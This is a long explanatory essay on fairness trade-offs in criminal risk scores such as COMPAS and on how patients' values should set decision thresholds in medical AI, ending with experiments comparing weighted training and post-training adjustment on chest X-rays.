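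The standard of equal error rates requires every group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, so that people who behave the same way are equally likely to be misjudged. For example, a Black defendant who would not reoffend should be no more likely to get a high score than a white defendant who would not reoffend.

Equal treatment requires the court to apply the same risk threshold to everyone. If it detains white defendants whose risk of violent crime is above 20%, it must also detain Black defendants whose risk is above 20%.

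COMPAS is roughly calibrated, and a court can easily apply one threshold to it. It fails the standard of equal error rates.

### Why the error rates differ

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this failure was unavoidable for a score that satisfied predictive parity. For any group and any threshold,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the score does not flag. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders it flags.

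The formula follows from counting people. Among 1,000 defendants with a base rate of 50%, 500 reoffend. With an FNR of 0.3, the score flags 350 of them. With a PPV of 0.7, those 350 are 70% of everyone flagged, so the score flags 500 people in all, including 150 who do not reoffend. The false positive rate is therefore 150 out of 500 non-reoffenders, or 30%.

A second group of 1,000 defendants has a base rate of 30% and the same PPV and FNR. The score flags 300 people in this group, made up of 210 of the 300 reoffenders and 90 of the 700 non-reoffenders, or about 13% of the non-reoffenders. The score is equally reliable in both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders, but a non-reoffender in the group with the higher base rate is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged.

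Suppose a court required equal false positive rates and the same PPV of 0.7. To bring the higher false positive rate down to 13%, the score would have to miss 70% of the reoffenders in the group with the higher rate, instead of 30%. The lower rate could not be raised to 30%, because even if the score flagged every reoffender in the group with the 30% base rate, that group's false positive rate would reach only 18%.

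The same arithmetic accounts for most of the gap in false positive rates in Broward County. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for white defendants as for Black defendants, the base rates in ProPublica's data would still have produced false positive rates of 27% for white defendants and 45% for Black defendants.

Some critics objected that ProPublica had set the cut-off for "high risk" too low. Chouldechova also found large gaps at a cut-off of 7. She pointed out that such a high cut-off fits poorly with estimates that a false negative in this setting is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. By the formula for thresholds, those ratios put the cut-off at a risk of 28% at most, and perhaps below 6%. About 60% of defendants with a score of 7 reoffend, so a cut-off there suits someone who thinks a false positive is 1.5 times as bad as a false negative.

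### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity concerns a yes-or-no label. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a matching result for the scores themselves. They set three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in each group.
- People who do reoffend have the same average score in each group.

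A score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

A short argument shows why. Let a be the average score of reoffenders and b the average score of everyone else, with both the same in each group. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so

p × a + (1 − p) × b = p

which rearranges to

p/(1 − p) = b/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The exception is a = 1 and b = 0, where the division is impossible because every prediction is perfect.

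Equal base rates guarantee only that some score meets all three conditions, and that score may be a useless one that gives everybody the same number. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two populations with the same average risk, one of which had more people at high risk. A single threshold still produced a higher false positive rate in that population.

Allowing small departures from each standard does not remove the conflict either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a lower limit on how far a score must fall short of the standards. If base rates differ by 20 percentage points and scores lie on average 0.4 away from the true outcome (0 or 1), the gap in calibration and the weighted gaps in average scores must add up to at least 0.08. More accurate scores or closer base rates would lower that limit.

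Going back to unaided judges would not resolve this conflict, because the theorem also applies to human estimates of risk. Judges also add problems of their own. In *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) cite research attributing about two-thirds of the gap between Black and white pretrial release rates to racial discrimination.

### Why minimising error does not choose between them

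An ordinary loss function has no term for groups, but training moves a model's scores toward the true probabilities. If each person's description contains everything relevant that race would reveal, those probabilities are calibrated for each race, so the scores tend to become calibrated as they become more accurate. This follows from the mathematics of training and is not a reason for a court to prefer calibration to equal error rates.

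*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) relates a risk score's error to its unfairness between groups. For a score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, a suitably weighted sum of three quantities is fixed by the score's accuracy and the groups' makeup. The three are the score's miscalibration between groups, the gap between groups in average score among reoffenders, and the same gap among non-reoffenders. Their weighted sum equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between one group's share of reoffenders and its share of non-reoffenders. In ProPublica's data, Black defendants are 66% of reoffenders and 55% of non-reoffenders, a difference of about 12 points.

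Halving the squared error would therefore halve the total. To that extent, improving accuracy also improves fairness, and a change meant to make scores fairer usually increases the total if it makes predictions worse. But two equally accurate scores can have the same total with different components, one with a large gap in average scores and the other with poor calibration. The loss function gives no basis for choosing between them. The total can also be misleading, because a gap that favours one group can cancel a gap that favours the other.

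Calibration and a single threshold do not rule out deliberate discrimination. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. The reoffending rate is 20% in both groups, and the official detains anyone with a risk above 30%. The official uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores prior arrests for white defendants and gives them all a risk of 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet only Black defendants are jailed. To detect this, an auditor would have to look at what information the official discarded.

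### What a fairness constraint costs

Corbett-Davies and colleagues asked how much public safety a court would give up to satisfy other standards of fairness. They assumed the court wants to prevent violent crime and counts each detention as a fixed harm. They proved that, without a fairness constraint, the best rule is to detain every defendant whose risk is above a single threshold. Requiring equal detention rates or equal false positive rates generally means using a different threshold for each race.

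They then estimated the loss for 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County. They trained their own model to predict a violent rearrest within two years, without using race, and set each rule to detain 30% of defendants. The table compares three constrained rules with a single threshold.

| Constraint | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
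|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold also had a drawback, because it detained 40% of Black defendants but only 18% of white defendants. Among people who had no later arrest for violence, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

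In ProPublica's violent-crime data, 652 of 4,020 defendants (16%) were rearrested for a violent offense within two years. At that rate, a 9% rise among those released, as in the last column, means fewer than about 15 additional violent reoffenders for every 1,000 defendants. Lawmakers have to decide whether equal detention rates justify that increase. The estimate leaves out long-term effects and treats every detention as equally harmful.

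Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, attack the target itself. As with predictive policing, the data record arrests rather than crimes, and police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct. They cite figures in which Black people make up 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. A constraint that makes a model worse at predicting arrests could therefore leave it no worse, or even better, at predicting crime. (Health care has its own targets that stand in badly for what matters.)

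This is a sound objection to treating the 9% as a measurement of crime. It also weakens ProPublica's error rates, since a "false positive" may be someone who offended without being caught. But Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that nobody has reliable data on who commits crimes. Their drug figures are less relevant to an estimate that uses violent arrests, and the research they cite on violence doesn't settle how large the bias is. They also say that a constraint avoids reducing safety only if its correction is no larger than the bias in arrests, but a rule of equal detention rates makes the same correction whether that bias is large or small.

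Their experiment does not show that fairness is free either. They tested models on 1,244 people, of whom 441 reoffended. Their counts for the ordinary model and the one they adjusted for equal rates of low-risk predictions come to this:

| | Ordinary model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged as high risk | 300 | 23 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 210 | 20 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 90 | 3 |

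The adjusted model achieves near-equality by calling almost everyone low risk. A court could get the same near-equality by ignoring the score. Corbett-Davies and colleagues held the number of detainees fixed, so their constrained rules could not achieve equality this way. The two sets of results are therefore not comparable.

A second pair of models, intended to equalize error rates, has a similar problem. The adjusted model flagged 180 reoffenders, down from 290, but it also raised 102 fewer false alarms. These changes nearly offset each other, so overall accuracy fell only from 76.5% to 75.9% despite the large change in whom the model flagged. The adjusted model also still flagged 7.5% of Black non-reoffenders, compared with 2.7% of other non-reoffenders.

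The loss from imposing fairness in Broward County is therefore uncertain. The 2017 figures may well be too high, but the 2026 experiment gives no better estimate. A better measure of the target would help more than another model. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), for example, cites researchers who rebalanced hiring data and seemed to reach parity on the usual measures. Data from audit studies, which test employers with comparable applicants, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

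### What a court may lawfully do

The choice of fairness standard also has legal consequences. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) connects the technical standards to two guarantees in the US Constitution. Due process concerns how the government reaches a decision, including which facts about a person may go into a score, and equal protection concerns how it treats people relative to one another.

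In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a law does not violate equal protection merely because it affects a larger proportion of one race, although unequal impact is relevant evidence. The error rates ProPublica reported would therefore not be enough by themselves to make the use of COMPAS unconstitutional.

Other decisions require the government to treat "similarly situated" people alike. This requirement favours a single risk threshold if "similarly situated" defendants are those who pose the same risk, but equal error rates if they are those who would go on to behave the same way. The first reading is easier to apply because a judge at a bail hearing can estimate risk but cannot know future conduct.

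Private employers face a different test, the four-fifths rule. If one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's rate, that is evidence of adverse impact. In Broward County, 41% of Black and 65% of white defendants had low scores, a ratio of 63%. An employer that hired people using a score with that pattern would have to justify the practice. Disparate-impact law covers employment, housing and lending, but not every government decision.

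Rules about which inputs a risk tool may use can conflict with calibration. ProPublica found that among people with a high score, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years. A judge who read the score the same way for both would overestimate women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe sells a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. Some state rules explicitly allow sex as a risk factor, but Nguyen and colleagues found that policies contradict one another on which demographic facts a tool may use.

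The harm from each type of error depends on how a score is used, and the law does not name one statistical standard for every purpose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive means detaining someone who would not have offended. Equal false negative rates may matter more for a screening test that only leads to a second look. The paper recommends calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads against one threshold.

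### Remedies and the objections to them

Developers can constrain training so that the program minimises prediction error only among models that keep the gap between groups within a limit. One method reweights and relabels the training cases until the gap is small enough. The finished model does not need to use race as an input, and the court can apply one threshold to everyone.

The legal objection is that the developer used race to choose the model. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who argues that using race to decide which other factors enter a model is not necessarily unlawful unequal treatment. The moral objection is that the developer is not being candid with the judge. The score looks like an estimate of risk, but the developer has adjusted it to serve another aim, and the judge can't tell by how much.

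Using a different threshold for each racial group is more transparent. The score stays the same, but the court might detain white defendants who score above 4 and Black defendants who score above 6. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that, among rules that equalize detention rates or false positive rates, thresholds of this kind prevent the most violent crime. But they are also the most vulnerable to legal challenge, because the government would be treating two people with the same score differently by race, and American courts examine racial classifications very strictly. A white defendant with a score of 5 could also object that it is morally wrong to jail him when a Black defendant with the same score is free. Supporters can answer that a single threshold jails far more harmless Black defendants than harmless white ones.

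A third approach adjusts the finished score. In one version, a developer replaces each score with the person's rank within their own group, so that a Black defendant riskier than 90% of Black defendants gets the same number as a white defendant riskier than 90% of white defendants. A single threshold then detains the same share of each group. This can be challenged legally on the same grounds as group thresholds, because the adjustment depends on race. The adjusted scores are also no longer calibrated, so a judge who reads them as a measure of danger will misjudge both groups.

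Another version equalises error rates by changing some decisions at random. Two defendants with identical records could then get different decisions by chance, which is hard to reconcile with treating similar people alike.

Some researchers keep the score calibrated and equalise errors only in the decision that follows. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes work that establishes when this is possible. This approach avoids the theorem about scores, but Chouldechova's identity still applies to the decision. If base rates differ and error rates are equal, a "high risk" label must be less reliable for the group with the lower base rate. The paper points out that people may change their conduct in response to the rule, and proves that a rule can then achieve both equal error rates and equal reliability. By the identity, this requires the groups' base rates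 to become equal.

A court can also change what a high score leads to. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention supervision and social services for released defendants. A false positive then means an innocent person attends some unnecessary appointments instead of spending months in a cell, so unequal false positive rates do much less harm.

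## Surveys of patients, and who should set the threshold

Unlike a court, which has to apply the same aims to every defendant, a hospital can base decisions on each patient's own values, as long as someone finds out what they are. Researchers have been asking patients about their values since the 1970s, and the patients' answers often differ from those of doctors.

### Trading one harm for another

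McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer. Surgery offered a better chance than radiation of being alive after five years, but the operation could kill them. The patients were strongly averse to any risk of immediate death. When the researchers combined these attitudes with survival data for both treatments, radiation was the better choice for several patients.

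Suppose again that a patient's utility is the square root of years lived. Suppose also that surgery kills 15% of patients at once and gives the rest six more years, while radiation gives everyone 4.8 years. Five-year survival is 85% with surgery and zero with radiation, but this patient's expected utility is higher with radiation (√4.8, or 2.19) than with surgery (0.85 × √6, or 2.08). A system that predicted five-year survival perfectly and recommended the treatment with the higher survival rate would give this patient the wrong advice.

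Doctors and patients can also disagree about which harm is worse. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, can send clots to the brain and cause a stroke. Blood thinners reduce the risk of stroke but can cause serious bleeding. Devereaux, Anderson and colleagues (2001), in *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation*, interviewed 63 physicians who treated the condition and 61 people at high risk of developing it, all in Nova Scotia. They asked how much a drug would have to reduce the risk of stroke to be worth taking, and how much extra bleeding would be acceptable. The patients cared more than the physicians about avoiding a stroke and less about avoiding a bleed. A physician who relied on personal judgement would therefore have withheld the drug from some people who would have wanted it.

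Patients also disagree with one another, so no single threshold would suit them all, even one set at the patients' average instead of the doctors'. In *Values and preferences for oral antithrombotic therapy in patients with atrial fibrillation* (2015), Alonso-Coello, Montori and colleagues reported interviews with 96 outpatients and 96 physicians about the same choice. Values varied widely in both groups, and the researchers concluded that a patient and a physician deciding together will often have conflicting values.

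### False alarms in cancer screening

Screening is a harder case because almost everyone screened is healthy. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, studied it with a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between two options whose features vary. The options were two CT scans for bowel cancer. The standard scan caught 85% of cancers and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy people. The enhanced scan caught 95% of cancers, or one more for every 5,000 people scanned, but raised more false alarms. Each false alarm led to a needless colonoscopy, and the researchers told participants that about one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel. They varied the number of false alarms to find the point at which each person would go back to the standard scan, then repeated the exercise for polyps,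 growths that can turn into cancer.

| | Patients (72) | Health professionals (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of additional false alarms accepted for one more cancer found | 4,250 | 1,250 |
| Median number accepted for one more polyp found | 22 | 6 |
| People who accepted every number offered for cancer | 27 | 3 |

The median patient's figure of 4,250 was the highest offered, so the true limit may be higher. At a perforation rate of one in 500, that figure means accepting eight or nine perforated bowels for each additional cancer found.

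Taken literally, the median patient's answer implies that the scan is pointless and that everyone should have a colonoscopy instead. If all 5,000 people had one and it missed nothing, doctors would find 1.5 more cancers than with the standard scan but perform about 4,740 more needless procedures, or about 3,160 for each additional cancer. The median patient would accept that tradeoff, but the median professional would not.

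Some of these answers probably express a refusal to miss any cancer rather than a considered trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms. The researchers showed further slides about the harms to participants who accepted the highest number of false alarms. About a third of those who had refused to set a limit for cancer then set one.

*Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening* (Dennison, Wright and colleagues, 2026) found a similar refusal in a larger group. In late 2024, 1,018 British adults chose online between two screening programmes and no screening. Each option listed lifetime outcomes per 1,000 people, including deaths prevented, false alarms, missed cancers and overdiagnosis (the treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm). Deaths prevented had by far the most influence on people's choices, and overdiagnosis had very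 little.

About two-thirds of the participants chose screening almost regardless of the numbers. The researchers estimated a 76% to 92% probability that people in this group would choose a programme that had harms and no benefits. Only about a quarter of participants traded benefits against harms. Members of the public who helped to design the survey had recommended leaving out the harms, but the researchers included them.

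The two experiments also differ widely in how many false alarms a benefit would justify. Dennison and colleagues estimated that one prevented death offsets between 110 and 200 false alarms. Boone's median patient accepted more than 20 times as many for one more cancer found, although finding a cancer doesn't always save a life. The questions differed in many ways, so neither figure refutes the other. But developers would build very different products depending on which survey they used to set the threshold.

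People may also misjudge how a false alarm will feel. The *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* describes a European survey in which over 60% of women would accept a 20% false-positive rate for a 3% chance of detecting cancer. It also describes two European studies in which women who had a false alarm were still worse off psychologically three years later than women with a negative result, but in an American study the additional anxiety had gone within a year.

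Dennison and colleagues conclude that public health bodies have a particular responsibility to weigh benefits and harms before they introduce a screening programme, since most people won't do so for themselves. That is a reason for experts to set some limits, but a weaker reason for them to set everyone's threshold, because the quarter who do weigh the numbers would lose their say and a very strong wish to avoid death from cancer is also a value.

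### The case against a built-in threshold

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements as part of their work. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wrote that people should demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of such mistakes inductive risk.

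Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had already answered that reporting a probability means accepting that the probability has that value. He was right, but for the two patients with the 15% scan, accepting that figure matters much less than the choice of threshold. If the software prints "15%" instead of only "no further action", they can still decide for themselves what to do.

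In 2022 Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel, Abhinav Jha and Anya Plutynski applied this reasoning to medical AI. A programmer who fixes one threshold for every patient, they argued, decides how bad each kind of error is for people whose views differ. Stanford HAI describes three possible designs:

- The software applies a fixed threshold, and the doctor sees only the recommendation.
- The software sets a threshold for each patient from the patient's answers to a questionnaire.
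- The software gives the doctor the probability of disease, and the doctor decides what to recommend in the light of the patient's wishes.

According to Stanford HAI, the four recommend the third design, and patient focus groups at Stanford and Washington University rejected the first two because both left the doctor out. In their published argument, Birch and colleagues also support a personalised threshold if a doctor reads the scan too and can overrule the software. They surveyed American patient-advocacy groups and found that most respondents were comfortable with AI only if a human also read the scan. Most also disliked the idea that a doctor or a program might hide the uncertainty from them, or resolve it without considering their values. Patients who join advocacy groups may want more involvement than others do, but these answers don't count against a personalised threshold that a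 doctor reviews.

The questionnaire is the difficult part. Birch and colleagues model it on the forms that financial advisers give to investors, whose answers to such forms can be unstable. One proposed item asks whether the patient would rather risk surgical complications from treating a benign tumour than risk missing a cancerous one. Agreement shows which error the patient fears more, but a threshold also depends on how much more. Stanford HAI gives the example of a 90% threshold for a patient who is averse to treatment. By the formula for thresholds, that would suit only someone who thinks a needless follow-up is nine times as bad as a missed cancer. In the screening surveys, typical participants thought a missed cancer was much worse than a needless follow-up.

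Asking patients directly for the exchange rate would solve this problem, but such questions produced the extreme answers about colonoscopy. Birch and colleagues acknowledge that a questionnaire's wording can sway patients and that many people have never heard of overdiagnosis. They want researchers to test the questions first, and they want patients to be able to depart from their usual attitude on a particular occasion. They also accept that some patients will have no preference or won't share it, so the software still needs a default threshold, which someone other than the patient has to choose.

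### Watson for Oncology

McDougall (2019) makes a related argument in *Computer knows best?* about software that recommends treatments. The main example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how well they prolonged life and sorted them into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). A patient with a terminal illness might care more about comfort and prefer an option lower on the list.

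McDougall argues that the patient's values should shape the ranking from the start. IBM could answer that the doctor and patient were free to discuss the list and choose something else, but in McDougall's view a discussion afterwards only lets the patient react to a ranking based on someone else's priorities. McDougall calls for "value-flexible" systems that rank treatments by each patient's goals. Such software might improve on ordinary practice, since many doctors seldom ask about those goals.

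In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Ezio Di Nucci objects that McDougall confuses AI with machine learning, overlooks how large datasets could make medicine more personal, and fails to distinguish evidence-based advice from the decision itself. On the last point, Di Nucci is right that a ranked list doesn't force anyone to follow it. But a list in traffic-light colours does more than report evidence, because ranking treatments requires an aim to rank them by. If the software had shown expected survival and side effects without ranking the treatments, Di Nucci's distinction would be easier to apply.

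Watson also had a more basic fault, which asking patients about their goals would not have corrected. Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, cite a report that Watson often gave "unsafe and incorrect" advice because it was trained on hypothetical patients instead of real ones.

### What doctors do with the advice

Giving the doctor the probability helps the patient only if the doctor uses it well. No experiment described here tests that directly, but in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested the closely related idea that doctors decide better when software leaves them more room to think.

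Their software advised on fluids and on drugs that raise blood pressure. For each patient, it found the 100 most similar cases in past records, grouped them by treatment, and recommended the treatment with the lowest in-hospital death rate. On the records of 6,928 patients, its advice looked better overall than what the original doctors had done, but not in several kinds of complex case.

The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six complex cases each. One group saw a single recommended treatment, another saw two or three options to consider, and the last saw up to three options to avoid. Every physician also decided one case without advice.

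| Advice shown | Physicians' choices that were optimal | Expected share if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The physicians who saw a single recommendation did best, although the recommendations were poor. They seem to have used the advice as a starting point. When it was good, they chose a neighbouring treatment (for example, the same fluids with a different drug plan) much less often than physicians without advice. They tended to choose one more often when the advice was poor, and these neighbouring treatments were usually better than the more distant ones. A few physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, but some of those who saw several options found the conflicting suggestions confusing.

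The only clear difference between types of advice was between the single recommendation and the options to avoid. The single recommendation's leads over no advice (p = 0.077) and over the options to consider (p = 0.14) could be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that any of this software improved decisions, but it does count against the assumption that less directive advice leads to better ones.

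Patients' values did not affect the result. Before the experiment, five critical care specialists had rated every possible treatment from "most likely harm the patient" to "most likely help the patient", and the top-rated treatments counted as optimal. The specialists did not know what each patient would have accepted to stay alive, and the software accounted only for deaths in hospital. A physician who honoured a patient's wish to avoid aggressive treatment could have scored badly.

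None of the groups saw a bare probability either, so the third design remains untested. But if doctors work best with a single recommendation that they can adjust, a threshold based on the patient's answers, which the doctor can overrule, may be easier to use than a bare probability. An experiment could test this by giving doctors the same patients, with a record of each patient's wishes, and judging the decisions by those wishes.

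### Predicting what a patient would want

Some patients can't answer a questionnaire because they are unconscious or have advanced dementia. A relative usually has to guess what they would have chosen. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised patient preference predictor, a language model trained further on material such as the patient's emails and records of earlier medical choices. The model would estimate which treatment the patient would have wanted.

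Annette Rid and David Wendler had earlier proposed predicting a patient's wishes from those of people of similar age, sex and background. Nathaniel Sharadin objected in 2018 that a statistic about similar people is the wrong kind of evidence about what this person wants. The personalised version partly addresses this objection by using the patient's own words and choices, but it needs a lot of private material, which the patient may never have agreed to share for this purpose.

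Other objections apply to both versions. Few people write about ventilators in their emails, and what they do write may reflect habits they would disown. Illness can also change what a person wants, and older records can't show that change. Many people also value making a decision themselves, even if someone else could correctly guess what they would choose. Defenders can reply that an unconscious patient can't make the decision anyway, and that a relative's guess has many of the same weaknesses. But a relative can explain and defend the guess to the doctor, while a model's explanation may have little to do with how it reached its answer.

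Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether a language model can learn a person's attitude to risk, and whether it learns more from what the person says or does. They asked 267 American adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs of money lotteries, then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. The participants next chose from 13 new pairs. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 predicted these later choices, one from the earlier choices and the other from the written instructions.

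| Information given to the agent | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| An AI-written description based on those choices | 73% |

Two informative earlier choices were enough to match the written instructions. The AI-written descriptions did about as well as the choices themselves, so people's preferences could apparently be put into words, but people found it hard to do this themselves. It was hardest for those whose choices often departed from expected utility theory.

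The participants were also poor judges of which method suited them. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, only 56% handed their decisions to that agent, which is not clearly better than chance. When given both a person's instructions and earlier choices that conflicted with them, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Two products with the same information about a client could therefore give different advice.

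These results suggest that a medical questionnaire should ask people to make concrete choices rather than agree or disagree with statements. But the improvement was modest. Predictions made without any information about the person were already right 65% of the time, and on the hard lotteries the better agent was right only 69% of the time. The lotteries also involved small sums, and the later ones closely resembled the earlier ones. Predicting whether someone would want a ventilator from their choices about other matters would presumably be much harder.

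### Whose attitude to risk should an AI agent adopt?

An AI agent that acts for someone, such as by booking flights or moving savings, needs an attitude to risk, even if nobody deliberately gives it one. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) ask whose attitude that should be and take three answers from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. On the deferential view, the agent should adopt the client's attitude as far as possible. On the required view, an outside standard, such as a legal rule or a theory of rational choice, determines the right attitude. On the permissive view, the agent may use any reasonable attitude, including its developer's.

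The choice depends partly on why risk attitudes matter to people. Suppose a cautious client learns that an adviser gambled the client's retirement savings and won, leaving slightly more money than a safe investment would have. If caution is only a means of having enough money, the client has lost nothing. But if the client also values not having savings put at risk, the client still has reason to object. The first view makes it easier to justify an adviser whose risk attitude differs from the client's, while the second supports deferring to the client.

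Clatterbuck and colleagues think the answer also depends on the agent's role. An agent that writes emails and arranges meetings in someone's name is a proxy, and should take risks as that person would. Other agents are more like off-the-shelf tools, which a developer can offer in a few versions with different levels of risk, as investment firms do with conservative, moderate and aggressive portfolios, and let an informed client choose. They list several compromises between full deference and one fixed setting for everyone, including an agent that follows the client except where the client's attitude is reckless.

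Full deference to a client's risk attitude has problems. A client who avoids every short-term loss may retire with far less money, and would hate that too. Human professionals don't defer completely either. A doctor need not order every test an anxious patient asks for, and a financial adviser may decline to help a client put all their savings into cryptocurrency. These examples support limiting deference but not ignoring the client's attitude, since most people are not indifferent to risk. In a well-known laboratory study that the report cites, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the test.

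The report cites the philosopher Lara Buchak's view that when nobody knows the client's attitude to risk, the agent should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. This doesn't settle the default threshold that Birch and colleagues need, because in medicine risk aversion can count for or against treatment. A developer who followed Buchak would still have to decide which outcome the cautious patient fears most.

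A client's attitude to risk is also hard to measure. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that different methods give inconsistent results for the same person, and that hypothetical choices don't predict real ones. The second problem applies to most of the patient surveys, because their participants were imagining a screening programme or an illness. Clatterbuck and colleagues' report, which OpenAI paid for, includes developers' legal and reputational interests among the reasons for limiting deference. Those interests are real, but a client has no reason to share them.

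Clients may not want an agent to act for them even when it shares their values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain and built three AI advisers for each of them. The first recommended the option that the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. The second made the same recommendation for different reasons, and the third used the person's values to argue for the opposite choice. After reading the advisers' replies to everyday dilemmas, participants most often picked the third adviser as the one to ask, in 40% of cases.

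Participants were more likely to reject all three advisers when the one they chose would act on their behalf (38% of cases) than when they would only consult it (12%). The dilemmas were hypothetical and concerned matters such as work and family, so the percentages may not apply to medicine. The difference still suggests asking patients separately what they value and how much of the decision they want to hand over.

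## Computer experiments on training for accuracy or for the client's aims

A developer who knows how much worse a patient considers a missed disease than a false alarm can use that information during training or afterward. In weighted training, the developer builds it into the loss function, so that some errors count for more while the model is learning. In adjustment after training, the developer trains the model for accuracy alone and then applies the patient's weights to its probabilities. The simplest such adjustment is to use the patient's own decision threshold. Both methods would lead to the same decisions if the model could learn everything there was to learn. Real models can't, and experiments have given conflicting results about which method serves the client better.

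### Chest X-rays with one disease weighted 99 to 1

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested the intuitive assumption that weighting errors in training by how bad they are for the client produces the model that the client wants. For example, if a missed pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the loss function would penalise it 99 times as heavily. They used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with either a single disease or "no finding". They trained a deep neural network on 70% of the images and tested it on another 20%.

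In weighted training, the loss for an image with the true label y was −w_y log p_y, where p_y is the model's probability for that label. The weight w_y was 99 times as high for one chosen disease as for any other label. For comparison, the researchers trained the same network with ordinary cross-entropy, which weights all labels equally, and then adjusted its probabilities with the formula

adjusted probability of y = w_y q_y / sum(w q)

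Here q_y is the accurate model's probability for label y, and sum(w q) adds up weight times probability over all the labels.

Suppose the accurate model gives an X-ray a 3% chance of pneumonia, a 17% chance of infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) and an 80% chance of no disease. Weighting pneumonia by 99 and the other two labels by 1 gives 2.97, 0.17 and 0.80. Dividing each by their total, 3.94, gives 75.4%, 4.3% and 20.3%, so the program labels the image "pneumonia". For a client who thinks a missed pneumonia is only ten times as bad as a false alarm, the same model and formula give 23.6%, 13.4% and 63.0%, and the label is "no finding". With only two labels, this method is the same as the threshold rule, because weights of 99 to 1 make the program report disease whenever the chance of disease is above 1%.

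The adjusted figures are no longer the chances of each disease, so a doctor who saw only "75.4%" would be badly misled. Weighted training has the same drawback, because it teaches the model to produce the adjusted figures directly. Anyone who knows the weights can recover the chances by dividing each figure by its weight and rescaling the results so they add up to 100%.

The researchers ran a similar test on two standard collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a different kind of network. They gave the extra weight to the hardest label in each collection, cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100. Because training involves chance, they repeated it five times for every condition, and the table shows the averages. Better results have lower weighted loss and higher classification utility, which gives credit for each correct label in proportion to its weight.

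| Label with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjustment after training | Utility, weighted training | Utility, adjustment after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
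| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

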